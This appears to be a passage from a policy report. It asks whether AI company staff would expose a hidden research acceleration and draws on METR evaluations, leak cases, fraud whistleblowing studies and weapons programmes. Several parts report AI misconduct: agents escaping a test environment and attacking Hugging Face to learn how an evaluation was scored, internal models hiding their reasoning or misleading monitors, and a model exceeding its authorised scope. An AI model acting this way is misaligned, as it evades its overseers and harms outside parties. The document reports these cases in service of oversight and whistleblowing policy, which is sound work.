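Outside testers also have difficulty telling whether research has already sped up. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the new model would now dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building the model. Testing the model, which METR had ten business days to do, helps answer the first question. A tester can answer the second only from internal evidence about the company's past. Anthropic reported that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion. METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text.

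METR had much more access that autumn but still could not determine precisely how much Anthropic's research had sped up. A single employee, who has only the records her job requires, is unlikely to do better.

### What researchers expect to see

Beliefs about the future also affect how people read ambiguous evidence. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected agents to get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually AI development. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how soon.

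Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. This could be because they have seen things that academics haven't, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, or because their colleagues talk about it every day. The interviews cannot separate these explanations. They also took place in August and September 2025, before most of the automation described above.

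The split has mixed effects on early warning. Employees who already regard automated research as a danger are less likely to overlook it or dismiss it as unimportant. But they are also more likely to mistake a month of unusually good results for a sign of it, and an academic whom a government asks for a second opinion may start out doubtful.

### False alarms and silence

A false alarm is most likely after an abrupt change in how people work. When a company gives its staff a much better coding agent, hundreds of them may feel within a week that everything has sped up, even though the same supply of chips still limits their experiments. A delivery of new chips could mislead even the training-run lead, because models would improve faster and learning curves would look steeper as the company spent more on them, whether or not its research had become more efficient. A single large discovery can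 also produce a few months of remarkable progress and then none, which is why Anthropic's threshold refers to a sustained doubling.

Staff are more likely to stay silent if the change is gradual. If progress sped up by 6% every month, it would be twice as fast after a year, but an employee who compared each month with the one before would never see a large difference. She might also have expected the speed-up. In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected AI to make it 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Someone who expects a rise of that size is unlikely to report it as an emergency when it comes.

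A company's own baseline can move too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) described the models' ability to speed up the company's research as "in line with current trends". That is reassuring only if the trend itself is safe, because a model can match a steepening trend and still be part of an acceleration.

People also lose their basis for comparison as they get used to AI. One developer in METR's later trial said that working without AI felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone in that position knows that working without AI is slower, but may no longer remember how long the work used to take. OpenAI reported that several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026 because agents were solving the problems, and one team stopped holding them. Falling attendance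 is a sign that AI is taking over some of the work, but nobody is likely to raise an alarm about it.

Companies could run experiments to recover a baseline for how fast their staff work without AI. METR suggests that future surveys could have some participants, chosen at random, go without AI tools for a month. It has also considered assigning some developers to use AI for all their tasks and others for none. Staff would get less done during either experiment, and a company that wanted to hide its speed would have no reason to run one.

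Staff can guard against misjudging the pace with less effort by choosing a comparison in advance. Company L's training-run lead could pick one finished model and keep recording how much computation it takes to train another that performs as well. At triple the old pace, that amount would fall as far in four months as it once did in a year. The measure doesn't depend on how busy anyone feels, and new chips would not distort it much. If the lead wrote down beforehand how large a fall would worry them and how many months it would have to last, they would be less likely to panic over one good run or get used to a long series of them.

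Few people could keep such a record. METR advises companies that survey their staff about acceleration to ask managers and productivity researchers before individual contributors, because managers and researchers can better judge the value of the extra work. Outsiders might soon help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators about the same access to its systems and data as its employees have. An evaluator with that access could independently keep the same record as the training-run lead, and could ask staff METR's questions without the company seeing who gave which answer. At Company L, which has no such evaluators, the engineer would probably be convinced of an acceleration long before the lead could demonstrate one.

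## How outsiders have learned of unreleased AI models since 2023

Since 2023, the public has learned of several unreleased models in ways their developers did not choose. The table lists ten cases in which outsiders learned of an unreleased model, undisclosed use of one, or unusual progress inside a company. It leaves out models that a company announced while preparing to sell them. The delay is the time from the event to the first public report.

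| Made public | What outsiders learned | Who revealed it first | Delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI had a project called Q* that alarmed some of its researchers | Staff, unnamed | Days after a reported letter to the board | The project was real; accounts of the letter conflict |
| June 2024 | Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without a safety board's approval | Former employee, named | About 18 months | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
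| July 2025 | An unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at a mathematics contest | Company | Days | Former medallists graded the answers for OpenAI |
| March 2026 | Anthropic had built Claude Mythos | Accident | About a month after internal use began | Anthropic confirmed it |
| July 2026 | Intruders had broken into Hugging Face; they proved to be OpenAI's agents | Victim | Three days; OpenAI found the cause four days later | OpenAI confirmed it |
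| September 2026 | OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Newspaper, with inside information | Unknown | Fits OpenAI's later releases |
| October 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model had written hundreds of mathematics papers | Company | Unknown | Software can check many of the proofs; others may contain errors |
| 5 November 2026 | Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it had three unreleased models | Outside evaluator | One to four months after training ended | Wide uncertainty; most key evidence withheld |
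| November 2026 | OpenAI's main measure of pretraining was improving about seven times faster | Company | About nine months | OpenAI's own figures; one critic suspects a measurement error |
| 24 November 2026 | Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release | Staff and others, unnamed | Unknown | The models exist; outsiders cannot check the rest |

### What staff revealed

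OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 over doubts about his candour, and he returned within days. On 22 November Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery, from a project called Q*, was a model that could solve some mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter, but it reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and a letter in a message to staff. The Verge then reported, citing one unnamed person, that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

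Outsiders could do little with this report, because school-level mathematics was a weak reason to fear for humanity and nobody published a test score or the letter itself. But the project was real. In July 2024 Reuters reported, this time after seeing an internal document, that OpenAI was working on better reasoning in a project called Strawberry, which staff had previously called Q*. In September OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. Staff had alerted the public to an important advance almost ten months before anyone outside could use it. The danger they reportedly saw in it did not appear in that time.

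The Bing case is the only one in which an employee put his name to a disclosure, which came out with the June 2024 open letter on the right to warn. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) names Kokotajlo and four other former OpenAI employees in the group. Several current employees signed the letter anonymously.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for offering few details. Kokotajlo's one specific allegation in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the charges lacked detail because the signatories' contracts forbade them from saying more.

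Later that month Microsoft changed its answer and told the New York Times, which had published the claim, that the test had taken place. For several days before that, outsiders had only Kokotajlo's word against a large company's denial. If Microsoft had not checked again, many readers would probably have treated the claim as a rumour.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case may not belong with these. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. The newspaper's source must have known about the results, but could have been an executive speaking with permission. The report is consistent with later events, since by 17 November Willison (2026) was writing on his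 weblog about reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The largest staff disclosure is Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of them outside the companies. They said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, that some internal models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

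The models' existence was already public. METR's 5 November assessment had covered three at Anthropic, and the OpenAI figures published earlier that month included an unreleased internal model. Mills reported the staff's fears and the arguments inside the companies, which the published figures did not show. Her sources gave no measurements or documents, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that she named none of the employees. Neither company denied the account in the replies she printed, and an Anthropic spokesperson volunteered that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. Outsiders had good reason to believe that many insiders were frightened, and several members of Congress took up the issue at once.

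The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has published a broader collection of 22 cases at AI and technology companies, 16 of them with anonymous sources. The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026 and mostly concern cuts to safety teams, harm to children, government contracts and gaps between public claims and internal reality. Some include specific allegations, such as that safety evaluations for flagship models had shrunk from months to days. None of the patterns that AIWI draws from the cases concerns the speed of research. The collection suggests that employees usually come forward about something that looks like misconduct, which a fast research programme may not. It can't show that staff never report on speed, since AIWI chose cases about safety concerns.

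### An accident and a victim

The public first learned of Claude Mythos in late March 2026, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model in a store of files that anyone could search. The draft described a system more capable than any Anthropic had released. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and attributed the exposure to human error in setting up its publishing software. According to the safety document published with the model, Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Anthropic announced a limited release on 7 April, so the leak revealed the model less than two weeks early.

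The draft's central claim held up. Mowshowitz, who has long argued that progress is speeding up more generally, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. No worried employee played a part in the discovery, and Anthropic could prevent a repeat by changing its settings. A company that never intended to release a model would also have less reason to draft an announcement.

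In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents were involved. The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The scale became public only on 26 August, when OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings. METR reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

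According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had said that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the site to cheat on an evaluation. METR's investigators later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored rather than steal the answers.

An outside company gave the first warning, four days before OpenAI realized it was the cause. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the public that week would have had to find the cause before the company's own security staff did. The victim noticed because the agents had reached its systems. Research that stayed on a company's own machines would have no victim, so victims' reports would probably miss a hidden acceleration unless something went wrong.

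### What companies and evaluators published

Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model to boast about its results. In July 2025 OpenAI researchers announced, with the firm's approval, that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Altman said OpenAI would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. In October 2026 The Next Web reported a much larger display in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mills adds that one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model. Outsiders learn from these displays that a company has models better at mathematics than its products, but the company chooses which results to show and when.

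Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* went further by including a series of measurements. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%. The other two scores correspond to about 40% and 47%. Pachocki emphasised that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

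The pace of the fall attracted the most attention. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe a fit of two straight lines to the scores by release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate it falls by 0.078 in six months, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate.

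This does not mean that OpenAI's research was moving seven times faster, since OpenAI attributed the steeper curve mainly to long-term research and computing investment. The score also misses many improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, despite being far more useful. Most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason. A company could therefore speed up sharply in those areas while this curve stayed flat.

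Some researchers doubt the curve itself. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, worried that its shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. The figures also may not correct for a change in how models split text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. That could distort comparisons between GPT-4 and later models, but it would not explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenization method again. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

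Comparing companies is harder still. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different labs' scores not directly comparable. Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits tied to such scores and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better, but he did not propose a first limit or a date.

For hidden acceleration, the delay before the public saw the data matters more than the exact multiple. The break in the curve came with models released from February, and the public first saw the curve in November. Staff with access to the scores could have noticed the break months earlier. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that leading labs normally guard such data closely as trade secrets. An employee who wanted to prove that pretraining had sped up would have had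 to leak the same figures that OpenAI hesitated to publish.

Anthropic's figures became public through METR, which worked with the company's records and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report covered three unreleased models, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. Using the same company index of benchmark scores, METR got 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, because it included unreleased models.

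METR also showed that a company can publish an accurate statement and still leave the public with the wrong impression. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning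 threshold. The public learned this almost three months after Anthropic's statement.

The public had to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would have been commercially damaging and would have shown others how to go faster. That is a fairly strong reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker one to withhold how fast the company is moving, which METR was free to publish.

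The same investigation showed how a genuine leak could mislead. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into them. If an employee had leaked the poll to a newspaper in October, readers would have seen a genuine document with a figure six times METR's central estimate for the company.

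Staff had been right about the direction, though. Mowshowitz argues that people with inside knowledge had been warning publicly for some time that progress was alarmingly fast, and that outsiders should have believed them. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had brought the speed of development into public debate in July, and in September Anthropic's alignment lead had publicly shared Amodei's warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Such appeals do not give outsiders a rate of progress to compare with the previous year's, and many people evidently waited for one before changing their minds.

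### How many came from staff

Staff were clearly the first source in three of the ten cases (30%): Q*, the Bing test and the fears that Axios reported. The share rises to 40% if an employee leaked the GPT-6.1 decision without permission. Companies revealed three cases themselves, and the other three came to light through an evaluator, an accident and a victim. With so few cases, one more or one fewer would change the share noticeably.

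Staff and companies disclosed different kinds of information. In the two cases where outsiders got figures for the pace of progress, the figures came from the company or an evaluator it had invited in. Staff revealed that a project existed, that a partner had skipped a safety check, and that people inside were afraid. Only one of the three staff disclosures had a named source, and none measured the pace of progress or came with a document that readers could inspect. Judging by these cases, outsiders would probably learn from Company L's staff that it had a powerful model and that some employees were frightened of it, but not that its research had tripled in speed.

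A more basic flaw is that the table includes only secrets that came out. If companies successfully kept ten other secrets of the same kind, staff exposed three of 20, or 15%. If they kept 90 others, staff exposed 3%. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer, so the 30% can't be used to estimate how likely staff are to expose the next secret.

Recent secrets are especially likely to still be unknown to outsiders. The Bing test took about 18 months to become public. If a secret from the second half of 2025 or later took as long, it would still be hidden in early December 2026. METR's report on Anthropic also lists a model from 2022 that the company never released.

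The public record may also understate the role of employees. A company that expects a leak may publish first and get the credit, even though its staff forced the decision. An employee who raises a concern internally and gets a project changed may leave no public trace.

All ten cases in the table concern OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers may have had less to reveal, or better control over what gets out. Reporters may also have more contacts at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff have argued about safety in public for years. If so, a hidden acceleration elsewhere would be less likely to reach the press than these cases suggest.

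## How often insiders expose secrets in other fields

Researchers who study corporate fraud also see only the cases that came to light, but they have hundreds or thousands of them instead of ten. Employees expose more frauds than any other group, but still only a minority, and usually after the fraud has run for a year or more. Staff on secret weapons programmes, which are more like a hidden research project, have kept quiet for longer.

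### Corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each major fraud at a large American company. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept only those against companies with at least $750 million in assets. They also excluded suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, because these are often frivolous. Further checks left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Most of the companies settled without admitting anything, so legally these cases remain allegations. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had prompted the exposure.

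In about 30% of the cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees were the first to reveal it in 17% of the other 152 cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were first in 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators in 13% each. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job includes policing such fraud, was first in 7%.

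The study credited only whoever started the process of exposing a fraud. Sherron Watkins, who warned Enron's chairman in an internal memo, is famous as the Enron whistleblower, but the study credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. It also acknowledges that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists it credited, so the 17% figure for employees could be too low.

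Employees exposed 27 of the 216 frauds, or one in eight, but that counts only frauds that came to light. Economists have estimated how many stay hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. New auditors, journalists and investors examined these companies much more closely and found frauds that would probably have stayed hidden. The comparison suggests that, in normal times, at most about a third of frauds at large companies come to light. If that applies to these 216 cases, employees publicly exposed at most about 4% of all frauds, including those never detected.

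Employees were also slow to expose fraud. In an earlier draft of the paper, with a slightly different sample, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) calculated how long frauds had run before each kind of person exposed them. The median was 20.9 months for employees, 14.7 for auditors and 9.1 for financial analysts and short sellers. Staff may not have hesitated for all of that time, because analysts and short sellers probably catch the frauds easiest to see from outside, which leaves the better-hidden ones to people inside.

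Speaking out usually went badly for the employee. In 37% of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower concealed their identity (the paper's introduction gives 45%). Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment. Dyck and colleagues point out that these people had decided speaking out was worth the consequences, so employees who kept quiet may have expected worse.

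Employees exposed a larger share of frauds where they could be paid for reporting them. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare cases, compared with 14% elsewhere, and healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous suits. Protection from dismissal had no visible effect. After a 2002 law protected employees who report fraud at listed companies, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. This is weak evidence that protection fails, because the same reforms made auditors far more active, which reduced everyone else's share.

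*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in 143 countries and territories. Most involve employees stealing from their employer. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they uncovered about 24% of all the frauds, and perhaps more, since some anonymous tips may also have come from employees.

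The typical fraud in this sample lasted 12 months. Investigators caught a third within six months, but 5% ran for more than five years. Frauds detected through tips also lasted a median of 12 months, compared with seven for those detected by automated transaction monitoring and six for those detected by surveillance. Organisations with a formal way to report fraud found it after 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one.

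The ACFE share is higher than the share for large public companies partly because it includes frauds that were never disclosed outside the organization. An employee who sees a colleague stealing can tell the boss, and whistleblowers who didn't use a formal reporting channel most often went first to their direct supervisor (32%). That works when the boss is not involved. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, compared with 23 months for frauds by owners and executives.

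Company L's secret belongs to its executives, so the figures for executive fraud and for public exposure are the better guide to it.

### Thirty people who spoke

Neither set of fraud cases explains much about why one employee speaks and another doesn't. To find out, Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from two public lists of notable cases, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower-support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the motives. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range.

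At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive. At least ten also had a grudge, and at least eight had some prospect of money. Because whistleblowers like to look noble, the study checked each person's account against other people's and against the incentives of colleagues in similar positions. The most common deterrents they had to overcome were the loss of social standing (at least 14 cases), fear of retaliation (13) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (12).

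Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, and half went outside straight away. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. At least two thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which was typically part of activity that lasted about three years. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

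At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. An engineer at Company L who sees only her own output would know far less. The sample is therefore more representative of people like the training-run lead or the executive than of most staff.

The main limitation is that the sample includes only people who spoke out and whose cases became well known. It cannot show that moral concern makes people speak out, because colleagues who kept quiet may have been just as troubled. Beri and Baker tried to address this by recording what they could about those colleagues, but the information was too patchy to publish. The focus on well-known cases probably also explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, whereas most of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases had anonymous sources.

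They make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports from AI whistleblowers:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any penalty that results from their report.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Prohibit retaliation by employers, and ideally enforce the ban before anyone complains.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
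5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that it is effective, for example with endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice service that helps people work out whether they have reasonable cause to report.

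The case for paying whistleblowers rests mostly on other research, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have rewarded them. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty than the 10% to 30% the SEC gives, since these whistleblowers may be giving up very lucrative careers. Payments would not help staff at Company L unless a law first made it an offence to hide a large acceleration. Without such a law, the advice service would not help them either if it could only tell employees whether they had seen a violation.

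Staffing would matter even without such a law. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and other reports in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that it has only 30 to 50 staff to sort through the reports. A report about an acceleration could easily wait months in such a queue.

### Secret weapons programmes

A fraud is usually committed by a few people inside an ordinary business. Weapons programmes are closer to Company L because the work itself was secret, and in the three below the organisation's leaders wanted to keep it secret. The numbers of people are approximate.

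| Programme | People involved | Time before exposure | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb | About 130,000 at its peak | Three years (1942 to 1945) | Soviet intelligence, from spies inside; the public, from the US government |
| Soviet biological weapons | 30,000 to 60,000 | 16 years to the first senior defector (1973 to 1989), 19 to public admission | British and American intelligence, then the public |
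| Israeli nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at the main site, some 150 of them in its most secret plant | 28 years from the start of construction (1958 to 1986) | Foreign governments suspected it early; the public learned details from a technician |

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know what they were making, and many found out when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Some of the scientists who did know objected. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and agreed not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues signed a petition urging Truman to consider his moral responsibility before using the weapon. They sent it through official channels, and it almost certainly never reached him. None of these scientists went to the press, which the government had asked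 not to mention atomic research.

But some insiders did reveal the secret to a rival government. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. So did Theodore Hall, a physicist who joined the project as a teenager and later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Like most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, Hall acted partly for moral reasons, but his disclosure did not inform the American public.

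The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme around 1973, just after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its civilian arm, put the total workforce at about 60,000. The first strong public clue came in 1979, when an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it.

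Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 and became the most important insider to describe the programme. Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leadership in private but told the public nothing for over two years. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Mordechai Vanunu is the only insider in these programmes who took the secret to the public. He worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona from 1976 until he lost his job in 1985, and he left with about 60 photographs. The Sunday Times had nuclear scientists examine the photographs and question him before it published his account in October 1986. American officials had known about the reactor since 1960 and had concluded by the 1970s that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu's evidence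 suggested a much larger arsenal than most experts had assumed. Before the account appeared, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel. He served 18 years in prison there, more than 11 in solitary confinement.

These three famous programmes are not a representative sample, and a programme that stayed completely secret could not appear in the table. But they cast doubt on the idea that a secret cannot survive if thousands of people work on it. The number of people who understand the secret is what counts. At Dimona that was probably nearer to 150 than 2,700, and at Company L it is at most 400.

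### What carries over to Company L

Employees at AI companies will probably also tend to raise concerns internally first. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied did so, as did the scientists who signed Szilard's petition. If an employee at Company L stopped there, as most of the Manhattan Project's dissenters did, outsiders would learn nothing from them.

Spying on the Manhattan Project also supports Kokotajlo's worry that a foreign government could learn of an acceleration before people at home who might object to it. An employee who sold or gave away Company L's methods would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

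Fraud is a poor comparison because people who commit it break a known law and tend to create evidence when they cover it up. Only 11% of the ACFE cases involved no attempt to hide the fraud, and the most common method of concealment was to create false documents. Company L doesn't need to falsify anything, because it can keep accurate records of its experiments and computing power private.

Company L's staff are in some ways freer to speak than the insiders in the weapons programmes. Manhattan Project scientists worked under wartime security, and Soviet biologists who talked risked their lives. Company L's staff can resign, find another well-paid job and talk to friends at other laboratories. Some are also afraid of what they are building, a motive to speak that accountants who uncover fraud rarely have. Even severe penalties don't silence everyone. Intelligence agencies account for a fifth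 of Beri and Baker's cases, more than any other industry.

Time is the largest difference. A warning that arrives after a year can still be useful against a fraud that would otherwise run for three. If Company L's acceleration stayed hidden for 12 months, like the typical ACFE fraud, the company would make as much progress as it used to make in three years before anyone outside knew. If it stayed hidden for 20.9 months, the typical duration of frauds exposed by employees, the company would make more than five years' worth.

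## What speaking out costs staff who hold equity

Like an accountant who exposes a fraud, a researcher at a leading AI company who speaks out usually risks her salary and career, but she may also risk shares worth millions of dollars. How strongly that discourages her depends on which shares the company could still take away and how soon she can sell the rest.

### How equity ties people to a company

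Many technology companies grant shares that vest, or become the employee's to keep, over four years, and people who leave early forfeit whatever has not vested. An employee halfway through a $4 million grant would lose $2 million if the company fired her, whatever the reason.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them. Staff usually wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. The company arranges the sale and can often decide who takes part, so a former employee who has angered it may be unable to sell her valuable shares.

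After a company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling for a fixed period. The company usually has less power over vested shares by then, but their price can fall before the holder can sell. An employee who expects her warning to lower the price has a reason to wait until the lock-up ends.

A non-disparagement agreement can put vested shares back at risk if staff can keep them only by never criticising the company. Unvested shares give staff a reason to keep quiet while they work there, and an agreement like this can give them a reason to keep quiet for the rest of their lives.

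### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity. Vox also reported that the company had warned a departing employee that people who didn't sign would be excluded from future tender offers.

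Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, wrote that he resigned after "losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly" in building artificial general intelligence, in a post quoted in Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. He refused to sign and, according to AIWI, risked about $2 million in vested equity, which was 85% of his family's net worth. Losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000.

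The day after Vox's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise bound both sides. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits media coverage for the reversal and says the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

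If Altman's account is right, the clause worked without OpenAI ever using it. AIWI cites an estimate that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Some of the others may have had nothing critical to say, but outsiders couldn't tell them from people the contract had silenced.

Less than two weeks after the reversal, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to end non-disparagement agreements and not to punish criticism about risk by interfering with vested shares. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* includes the full text. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory still working in the industry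 who gave his name. Current OpenAI employees with unvested shares had the most to lose by being identified, though 13 people are too few to separate the effect of equity from that of job security.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety and security committee. But hotline reports went to the company, and staff who wanted to raise concerns outside it still had to work out what their contracts allowed.

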